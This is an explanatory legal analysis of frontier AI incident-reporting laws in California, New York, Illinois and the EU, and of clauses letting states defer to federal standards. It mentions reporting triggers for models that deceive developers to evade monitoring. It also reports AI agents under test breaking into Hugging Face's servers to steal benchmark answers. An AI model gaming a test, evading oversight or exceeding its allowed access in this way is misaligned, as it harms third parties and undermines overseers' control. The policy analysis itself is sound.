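# Federal-deference clauses and cross-border sharing of confidential frontier AI safety reports

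## The confidential reports and the authorities that receive them

Three US states and the European Union require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report on the dangers of those models. Each company publishes its safety policy and a summary of its tests on its website. It sends the rest to a government office in confidence, because an account of how a model evaded its monitoring, or of what an unreleased model can do, would help competitors and attackers as well as regulators. Who receives the confidential reports depends on two further sets of rules. Under the first, a state may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own reporting duty. Under the second, an authority that holds a report may pass it to another authority. Whether these rules increase scrutiny of developers, and how much they lead to leaks and legal conflict, depends a good deal on what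 the reports contain and who gets them first.

### The four laws and their dates

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Reports under it go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's law-firm summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly the same as SB 53, repeating much of it word for word, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office within the Department of Financial Services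 (the DFS office) will receive the reports.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives the reports, and the state Attorney General also receives incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as one template that now works as a national standard in practice. Incident reports and the periodic summaries described below fall due from 2027, though the law firm's summary could suggest that incident reporting begins only in 2028. The Act applies that later date to two other duties, publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor.

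As of October 2026, Cal OES is the only one of the three state recipients to which reporting is already mandatory.

The EU AI Act sets similar duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office supervises compliance. The Act states the duties briefly, and most of the detail, including every EU deadline given below, comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show compliance another way.

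### Who has to report, and about what risk

The three states' definitions are almost identical. A *foundation model* is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run ends, as Cooley points out.

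A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must submit confidential incident reports, but only large ones must also submit confidential periodic summaries of risk from internal use.

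Both duties rest on the idea of *catastrophic risk*. In all three states this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

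- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York and Illinois statutes also do not count a fall in share value as property damage. Counting it would make the billion-dollar figure easier to reach.

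Some commentary still uses figures for New York that the March 2026 amendments removed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's threshold as 100 people and its minimum computing costs as $100 million, both from the version that Hochul signed in December 2025.

The EU AI Act applies more broadly than state law. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the state threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes large-scale effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A developer can therefore be required to report to EU authorities but not to California's.

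### What counts as a critical safety incident

The states require a report for four kinds of event:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), if death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
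4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen weights and loss of control must be reported only once someone has died or been physically injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk can qualify without casualties, because the definition of that risk includes property damage above $1 billion. Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, but the developer must judge whether the behavior shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is open to argument. If a foreign intelligence service copied the full weights of a frontier model and nobody was harmed, the theft alone would not require the developer to notify any of the three states.

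In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what amounted to an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Some 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a state legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His reading is understandable given the wording of the triggers. The attack injured nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, caused well under $1 billion in damage. The deception trigger comes closest, but it concerns deception directed at the developer's own controls, and the developer would also have had to find materially increased catastrophic risk. The public learned details of the attack from OpenAI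 and outside investigators. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who carried SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

The EU's term, *serious incident*, is broader. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured. A developer that has signed the Code must therefore report the theft described above to the AI Office, even though none of the states would necessarily hear about it.

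### The two state documents and their European counterparts

The *incident report* gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the reporting forms the three laws prescribe, the developer also states whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The states differ most on reporting deadlines. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That faster notice goes to the appropriate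 police or public safety body, which may not be the office that handles ordinary incident reports.

The *internal-use summary* covers models used inside the company that developed them, whether or not the public ever gets access. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. In California the developer may set a different reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES, while in New York and Illinois the state office must agree to the change. The duty covers only assessments the developer has carried out, and the reporting provisions give the office no right to demand the full assessment. The summary's rigor will depend heavily on the developer's own methods. Cal OES receives both kinds of report through a single confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*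 page. Members of the public can use the same portal to report an incident.

Europe's serious-incident report is fairly similar to the state incident report. The Code sets the deadline by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must submit an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The state laws do not require similar follow-up reports.

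The closest European counterpart to the internal-use summary is the *Safety and Security Model Report*, in which a signatory describes the model, its assessment of systemic risks and the safeguards it has chosen. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the signatory explains the delay and files an interim version. It is fuller than a quarterly summary, but it is triggered by release, so a model that a company uses only for its own research could appear in several state summaries before the AI Office receives a Model Report on it.

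| Document | Recipient | Deadline | Public-records status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | Exempt from the California Public Records Act |
| California internal-use summary | Cal OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Exempt from the same act |
| New York incident report | DFS office | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Exempt from the Freedom of Information Law |
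| New York internal-use summary | DFS office | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Apparently meant to be exempt; the cross-reference is faulty |
| Illinois incident report | Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Exempt from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act |
| Illinois internal-use summary | Illinois emergency agency | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Exempt from the same act |
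| EU serious-incident report | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | No blanket exemption; confidentiality duties and exceptions to EU access law apply |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | By market release, with limited grace | As above; the Code may also call for a published summary |

### What the public can and cannot obtain

A public-records exemption lets the office withhold a document from anyone who requests it under the state's open-records law. California's exemption, in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowing employees. By its wording, the exemption for incident reports applies to those submitted to Cal OES, so a 24-hour warning to a police department would need another exemption, such as those for investigative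 files.

New York's version probably contains a copying error. The exemption covers reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California put its summary duty in the section on transparency, and the New York drafters seem to have moved the duty to the section on reporting while keeping the old cross-reference. A court might well correct this based on the provision's evident purpose, and the general exemption for trade secrets would protect much of the content anyway. But New York courts read exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law narrowly, so until the legislature corrects the text, a requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries.

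Illinois also protects the confidential version of its annual audit report. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and the Illinois General Assembly exempted from disclosure any unredacted copy or auditor's working papers that the state receives.

At the EU level, people may request documents from the Commission under a general access regulation, which has exceptions for commercial interests and public security. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to respect confidentiality.

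Besides exempting reports from public requests, the state laws limit which government staff may read internal-use summaries. California and Illinois require a specific need to know, and New York requires authorization. None of the three applies its restriction to incident reports. The public will receive anonymized, aggregated accounts of incidents once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

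### Four things that can happen to a reporting duty or a report

Later sections turn on four mechanisms with different legal effects:

- **Deference:** a state voluntarily treats compliance with a federal standard, which its own agency has designated, as compliance with the state's duty.
- **Preemption:** federal law displaces the state's duty whether or not the state agrees.
- **Transmission between authorities:** an office that already holds a report passes it to another public body within the same country or within the EU, and the developer's original duty stays in place.
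- **Exchange with foreign regulators:** an authority sends confidential information to a regulator in another legal system, where different secrecy and disclosure laws govern the copy.

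## How the state deference clauses work

Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois each put a deference clause into their frontier AI law so that a developer could follow one set of reporting rules instead of two. Under all three clauses, a state agency first designates a federal standard, and a developer then declares that it will follow that standard. The clauses differ on how much of the state law a developer can satisfy this way and on whether the state still receives the reports.

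### California's clause, step by step

California's clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, which also contains the duty to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES may adopt regulations designating one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents, but each document must first pass two tests.

Under the equivalence test, the document must contain standards or requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's own. The Legislature did not define the phrase. Cal OES would presumably compare which events must be reported, how soon the report is due and what it must contain, and a federal rule could easily be stricter on one of these points and looser on another. Suppose a federal agency required reports of stolen model weights within 24 hours, whether or not anybody was hurt, but did not require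 reports of models that deceive their developers. That rule would be much stricter than California's on theft but would omit one of California's four triggers. The clause gives Cal OES no method for weighing the added strictness against the omission. It does specify that the federal document does not need to require any report to California.

Under the purpose test, the document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk", as the Act defines catastrophic risk. A general data-breach rule might well require a developer to disclose a theft of model weights quickly, but it would probably still fail this test because its drafters meant to protect personal data.

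Cal OES may decline to designate a document that passes both tests. The clause sets no deadline and gives developers no right to a designation. Cal OES has to act by regulation, so it would normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Critics of a weak federal standard could therefore object before any developer could rely on that standard.

A developer that wants to use the federal route must then declare its intent to Cal OES. A developer that files no declaration stays under California's 15-day rule, even if it also has to obey the federal one. After declaring, a developer counts as compliant with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the designated federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates California's Act.

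The words "to the extent" leave room for argument. If Cal OES had designated the federal rule that omits deception, a developer that had declared its intent might then catch a model subverting its monitoring. The developer could argue that it had done everything the federal rule required, so it complied with the whole California section and owed Cal OES no report. The Attorney General could answer that federal compliance counts only for what the federal rule covers. The wording probably favors the developer, since the phrase refers to how far the developer meets the federal standard, not how far that standard matches California's. But the Attorney General could point out that the Act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Cal OES could avoid the dispute by refusing to designate any document that omits one of the four triggers.

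Either the developer or Cal OES can end the arrangement. The developer may revoke its declaration, apparently at any time, since the clause has no notice period. Cal OES may choose whether to designate a federal document, but it must revoke the designating regulation if the document no longer passes the tests. Repealing a regulation takes time, and the developer's protection lasts until Cal OES has done it. If a federal agency loosened its rule, developers could go on relying on the looser version for some months.

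### How voluntary guidance can become binding

California's clause lists federal guidance documents alongside laws and regulations. Federal laws and regulations bind a developer whatever California does, but guidance documents usually don't, because agencies publish them to recommend practices. Guidance documents can still qualify under the clause, which covers documents that either impose requirements or merely state standards.

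Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance recommending that developers report incidents within 72 hours, and Cal OES designates it. A developer may ignore the guidance unless it has declared its intent to follow it, in which case missing the 72-hour deadline violates California law. The federal agency could do little about a missed deadline, but California's Attorney General might be able to sue.

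The law firm McDonald Hopkins saw the same possibility in the Illinois Act. Its *Big tech, meet big oversight* observes that the Illinois Attorney General could enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. Thompson Coburn, another law firm, likewise warns that failing to meet a designated federal standard violates the Illinois Act. Both firms leave out a necessary condition. In all three states, the violation arises only after a developer has declared its intent to comply with the federal standard, so the state cannot use the clause to impose that standard on a developer that never chose it.

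Thompson Coburn also notes that federal AI policy has favored voluntary, industry-led safety measures, so the federal document could realistically be guidance. A developer has the least to gain from a declaration in that case. When a federal regulation already binds the developer, a declaration spares it a second report under a second set of rules. But if the federal document is voluntary, the developer could ignore it and send one report to Cal OES within 15 days. A declaration would then make sense mainly for a company that already planned to follow the guidance, or one that would rather give a sensitive account of its model to a federal agency than to a state office.

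Developers may also be liable for failing to meet standards unrelated to incident reporting. The equivalence test concerns a document's standards for incident reports, but the sentence that creates the violation refers to the designated document's standards without limiting them to incident reports. If Cal OES designated a long guidance document with chapters on testing and security, a developer might violate California law by missing a testing recommendation that California never adopted. Cal OES could try to prevent this by designating only the chapter on incident reports.

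### A report on day four

The declaration can leave a developer worse off. Suppose that Cal OES has designated a federal regulation with a 72-hour deadline, and that a large frontier developer has declared its intent to follow it. The developer discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, so its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It sends the report to the federal agency at 3 p.m. on Thursday, six hours after the deadline, and sends the same report to Cal OES.

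California's ordinary deadline is March 16, so without a declaration the developer would have met the state's rule with 12 days to spare. With the declaration, the six-hour delay is a violation of California law. The fact that Cal OES received the report in good time does not help, because the clause makes the failure to meet the federal standard a violation in its own right. (The copy to Cal OES does matter for the comparison. California's ordinary duty is to report to Cal OES itself, so a report sent only to Washington would not satisfy it on any day.)

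Whether the developer would face a civil penalty for the lapse is less certain. California's penalty section applies to a large frontier developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13", and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The Attorney General would argue that the deference clause is part of Section 22757.13, so the section required this developer to file the federal report within 72 hours. The developer would reply that it did report, and well within the only deadline that the section itself sets. A smaller frontier developer with the same lapse would also be in violation but would face no civil penalty, because the penalty section covers only large developers.

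The developer could also have avoided the California violation by revoking its declaration on Wednesday. The 15-day rule would then have applied again, although the developer would still have owed the federal agency a report by Thursday morning. Revoking on Friday would have been too late, because the violation had already occurred. This looks like a weakness in the clause, because a developer that expects to miss a federal deadline can return to the slower state rule for that incident and perhaps file a new declaration afterwards.

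New York and Illinois have their own 72-hour deadlines, so a report on day four would be late there with or without a declaration, assuming the state and federal deadlines run from the same moment. A declaration changes the timing in those states only if the federal standard sets a shorter deadline, for example 24 hours for every incident.

### New York's copies, and what Cal OES would lose

New York's counterpart is in subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 of the General Business Law. The codified text, *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), keeps nearly all of California's wording. The DFS office may designate a federal standard by regulation, the same two tests apply, a developer must declare its intent to meet the standard, and failing to meet it is a violation. The one duty New York adds is that a developer relying on a federal standard must send the DFS office copies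 of the incident reports the standard requires "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities".

Cooley describes this duty correctly, then adds that the mechanism "mirrors the TFAIA's approach", referring to California's Act. This fairly describes the overall design, but readers could wrongly infer that California also gets copies. Neither the bill Newsom signed nor the codified section that Counsel Stack reproduces requires anyone to send Cal OES a copy.

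The copy duty could leave the DFS office better informed than its own reporting rule would. New York's incident report is short, and later amendments are optional. If the federal standard required a fuller report, or updates during an investigation, the DFS office would get copies of those too. However, the duty covers reports "required by such federal standards", so a developer following voluntary guidance might argue that it owes no copies because the guidance requires nothing. The argument seems weak, because the clause expressly lets guidance qualify and refers to "requirements" that guidance may state. The DFS office could still remove the doubt in the regulation that designates the document.

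In California, a developer could report an incident only to a federal agency and still comply fully with state law. The most obvious consequence is that Cal OES, which must review developers' incident reports and may forward them to other agencies, would have no report to review or forward. A member of the public might still report the same incident, and Cal OES may choose to review that report, but it would seldom contain what the developer knows.

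The loss would carry over into the annual public account of incidents, which by law covers those "that have been reviewed by the Office of Emergency Services since the preceding report". An incident that only a federal agency had reviewed would not belong in it. The reported number could therefore fall because developers had moved to the federal route, even if the actual number of incidents did not. The Legislature and the Governor, who receive the account, could misread the fall as an improvement. The triggers are narrow enough that a normal year may produce only a handful of reports, so even one or two missing incidents could make the account misleading. The first account is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature.

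Cal OES would also find it hard to know when a developer had broken the federal rule. In the day-four example, it could compare the time of discovery with the time of the report only because the developer had sent it a copy. If the developer had reported only to the federal agency, California's Attorney General would have had to learn of the delay from that agency, the press or an employee. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents when they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the Act, which helps somewhat, but enforcement would still depend on someone coming forward.

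Cal OES might try to fix this by requiring developers to send it copies as a condition of designation, but its power to do so is doubtful. The clause authorizes regulations that designate federal documents, and Cooley points out that California's Act does not give the agency broad rulemaking authority like the DFS office's. A developer could argue that the condition adds a duty the Legislature left out. Cal OES has more freedom to refuse a designation, and it could tell developers that it will designate nothing until they agree to send copies voluntarily. Only the Legislature could make the copies mandatory beyond dispute.

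### Why the internal-use summaries stay outside both clauses

Neither California's deference clause nor New York's affects the internal-use summaries, because of where each legislature placed the duty to send them. California's duty is in section 22757.12(d), but its clause treats a developer that follows a designated federal standard as compliant with "this section", which is section 22757.13. That section mentions the summaries only to make Cal OES set up a confidential channel for them and limit who may read them. It does not require developers to send the summaries, so the clause does not excuse developers from sending them.

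New York's drafters moved the summary duty into the same section as the deference clause. If they had kept California's phrase "this section", a developer following a federal incident-reporting standard could have claimed that it no longer owed the DFS office any summaries. They instead wrote "subdivision three", which contains only the duty to report incidents, and put the summary duty in subdivision two.

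In both states, the equivalence test covers only standards for reporting incidents, and it would make little sense for a federal standard with no rule on internal use to excuse a developer from reporting on internal use. A large frontier developer that has declared its intent would therefore still have to send its summaries to Cal OES and the DFS office, and publish its safety framework and transparency reports. This holds even if the federal standard has a stricter version of these duties, because neither clause lets the agency extend the relief to them.

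For California, this partly offsets the loss of incident reports. A summary might show that a developer had become more worried about a model it was using internally, and Cal OES could then ask whether something had happened. But a summary describes the developer's assessment of a risk and does not have to mention a particular incident.

### The broader clause in Illinois

Section 17 of the Illinois Act, as the General Assembly passed it, uses the same basic mechanism as the other two states' laws. However, a federal document has to meet more conditions, and a developer that follows the document may gain relief from far more of the state law.

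The federal document must set incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act, though, as in the other states, it need not require reports to the state. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". This test covers the document's methods as well as its aim, whereas the California and New York tests cover only its aim. Finally, the document must require large frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

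That last condition is demanding because the federal audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting. Illinois's own audit checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. A federal standard would thus apparently have to require audits of incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit does not directly cover. Illinois developers need no audit until 2028, but the condition has no starting date, so a federal rule without audits could not qualify even in 2027. Voluntary guidance would also have difficulty qualifying, because the document has to require the audits, and a recommendation does not obviously do that.

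In return, a developer that follows a designated document counts as compliant with "this Act" in Illinois, compared with "this section" in California and "subdivision three" in New York. The law firm Wilson Sonsini accordingly calls the Illinois mechanism broader than the other two. Read literally, the relief could extend beyond incident reports to the internal-use summaries, the published framework, the annual audit and even the Act's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers.

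It is hard to believe legislators meant that filing federal incident reports on time would free a company to punish a whistleblower. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the relief more narrowly, as compliance with the "corresponding requirements" of the Act. On that reading, meeting a federal requirement would satisfy only its Illinois counterpart, and a developer would keep sending internal-use summaries unless the federal standard had a similar requirement. The reading is sensible, and the words "to the extent" give it some support, but "corresponding requirements" is the law firm's phrase and does not appear in the statute. The Illinois agency could reduce the uncertainty by refusing to designate a document with no counterpart to the summaries, and the condition about equivalent ways of managing risk gives it grounds to do so.

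The Illinois agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, "shall designate on its website" a process for declarations and one or more qualifying documents. It has no express discretion to refuse a document that meets every condition, but it has a good deal of latitude in deciding what counts as substantially equivalent. Designation on a website should be quicker than California's rulemaking and give outsiders less opportunity to object.

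If a designated document later becomes too weak, the agency must issue updated guidance on its website. Section 17 does not provide that a developer's relief ends at that point; the only ending it provides for is revocation by the developer. A developer could argue that it remains compliant under a standard the agency has dropped. The state would reply that the relief depends on a "designated" document and that this one is no longer designated.

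Illinois, like California, does not require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports. If a developer declared its intent to comply through federal requirements, both the agency and the Attorney General could stop receiving its incident reports, and the state's annual public account would have the same gap as California's. If "this Act" is read literally, the two offices might also stop receiving internal-use summaries and redacted audit reports.

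The Illinois penalties also cover breaches of the deference clause less clearly than California's do. The Illinois penalty section covers a failure to report an incident "as required by Section 15", but the deference clause is in section 17. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty for a report on day four, because it would break section 15's own 72-hour limit. But if the federal deadline were 24 hours and the developer reported to everyone after 48, it would violate the Illinois Act through the deference clause while complying with section 15, and it could argue that no penalty applies.

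| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates, and how | Cal OES may, by regulation | DFS office may, by regulation | Emergency agency must, on its website, after consulting the Attorney General |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, ways of managing catastrophic risk, and audits |
| State duties a developer can satisfy | Section 22757.13, mainly incident reporting | Subdivision three, incident reporting | "This Act", perhaps only the corresponding parts |
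| Internal-use summaries | Still due | Still due | Possibly covered |
| Copies of federal reports | None required | To the DFS office, at the same time | None required |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | Cal OES must revoke the regulation | DFS office must revoke the regulation | Agency must update its website; effect on existing declarations unclear |

### Where the clauses came from

Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked him for a much broader provision than the clause California adopted. The company's chief global affairs officer made the request in an August 11 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with its state requirements once the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had entered into a safety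 agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication, and that national bodies can carry out tests that states cannot, because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise.

SB 53 was still changing at the time. An earlier analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes a version that required annual third-party audits and had the Attorney General publish the yearly summary of incidents. Amendments of September 5 then added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the bill and made Cal OES the recipient of incident reports, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the final Senate vote. The deference clause gives its powers to Cal OES, so its present wording probably dates from those amendments. The analysis omits the clause from its list of the bill's provisions,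 so it doesn't help explain what "substantially equivalent" or "to the extent" should mean.

There is no direct evidence that the clause was a reply to OpenAI's letter, though the dates would fit, and the Legislature rejected most of what Lehane had proposed. Signing the EU code does not satisfy any part of SB 53. An agreement with a federal agency does not either, because the clause requires a law, regulation or guidance document and actual compliance with it. The Act makes a much smaller concession for contracts between a developer and a federal body: it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with their terms.

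Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state would have to align its rules so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements" (also quoted in Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). He described the clause as a "compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements", which matches its narrow wording. He left any further alignment to the Legislature, which he asked to keep the "high bar" that SB 53 had set. OpenAI welcomed the result, telling reporters that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025).

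In the same message, Newsom wrote that the bill would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents", but the state can hardly do any of those things quickly without copies of the reports. He may have expected federal agencies to keep California informed, though the statute does not depend on their doing so.

New York added its clause in the March 2026 amendments, according to Cooley. The clause includes the copy duty that California's version lacks, apparently because lawmakers wanted to fix that omission. The same amendments removed the annual audit from New York's law, so a federal standard can qualify there without requiring audits.

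The Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, records that an Illinois Senate floor amendment replaced the whole text of SB 315, a bill introduced in January 2025. The Senate adopted four floor amendments before passing the bill on May 21, 2026, so descriptions of the Illinois clause from that spring may refer to wording that never became law. A separate bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, came closer to what OpenAI had asked of California. Unlike SB 315, it would have treated a developer as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444 would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

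### No known designation so far

As of early October 2026, there is no public report that any of the three agencies has designated a federal standard. The law firms that described the clauses treated them as provisions for the future. McDonald Hopkins, writing after Pritzker signed the Illinois Act in July, referred to federal requirements "should they be enacted". According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

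Only California could have a designation in effect before the end of the year, because the New York and Illinois clauses do not take effect until January 1, 2027. A last-minute designation by Cal OES is possible but unlikely. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally gives the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and the Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review it. A regulation first proposed in October would ordinarily not be ready by December 31 unless Cal OES used the faster emergency procedure.

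From January, the Illinois agency must designate "one or more" federal documents, with no stated exception if none qualifies. In that case, the practical course would be to publish the declaration process and leave the list empty. Until one of the agencies acts, a developer that sends its incident reports only to the federal government gets no protection from any of the three clauses, however strict the federal rules it follows.

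## Which federal rules could qualify, and what preemption would change

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, so state agencies had no such law to designate. The leading House bill would override the state laws that contain the deference clauses. Several bills and existing federal arrangements could still supply a standard. They differ in whether a developer must report at all and, if so, which events, how soon, and to whom.

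### The FRONTIER Act's wider definition of an incident

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9925 on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and a referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's four kinds of critical safety incident follow the state laws almost word for word. The one large difference is that the state laws require a developer to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone has died or been injured, a condition the bill omits.

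A developer would therefore have to tell the federal government about a theft of weights that hurt nobody. The bill also covers any unauthorized access to weights, so an employee who opened a weights file without permission could trigger a report. The July attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES judged to fall below California's threshold, would be much more likely to qualify under the bill, as a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control," and a developer could argue that agents pursuing a test too aggressively never left its control.

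A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Ordinary reports would go to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates. Every frontier developer would have to comply, whatever its revenue, and each day of a continuing violation could cost up to $1 million.

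Cal OES could designate these rules without much difficulty. They cover all four of California's triggers, two of them more broadly, and set a deadline about a fifth as long as California's. They pass the purpose test because the bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as California does. The DFS office could designate them too, because the federal deadline matches New York's.

The equivalence might not last, however, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. If the threshold rose to 10^27, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered by the federal rules but would still be a frontier developer in all three states. Cal OES would then have to decide whether a standard that exempted such developers was still substantially equivalent to its own.

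Illinois is a closer case because its clause also requires federal audits, which must cover incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the audit would cover part of the subject. But the audit provision doesn't mention the separate duty to send a report to the Under Secretary.

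The bill also defines large companies differently. Its thresholds are gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over 36 months, while Illinois's is revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A high-revenue company that trained one frontier model on a modest budget could therefore need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

### Why the June draft could pass in California and fail in New York

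Seven weeks earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer proposal, a House discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It lists three kinds of incident, none of which requires an injury: unauthorized access to or theft of model weights, loss of control, and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The third could be extremely broad, since a user who persuaded a chatbot to ignore a single safeguard might have caused such a failure. The draft does not list deception separately, but a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring would normally have defeated a risk-mitigation measure.

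The draft apparently gave developers 15 days to report, the same limit as California's. It was stricter than California on theft and loss of control because it did not require an injury. Cal OES could reasonably have found the draft substantially equivalent if it was satisfied with how the draft handled deception.

New York's DFS office would have had to compare the same 15 days with a state limit of 72 hours. A deadline five times as long is hard to describe as substantially equivalent. If a developer determined on June 1, 2027 that an incident had occurred, its report would be due in New York on June 4 and under the federal standard on June 16. The draft's broader list of incidents, which the DFS office might cite as compensation, wouldn't shorten that 12-day delay for an incident that both laws cover.

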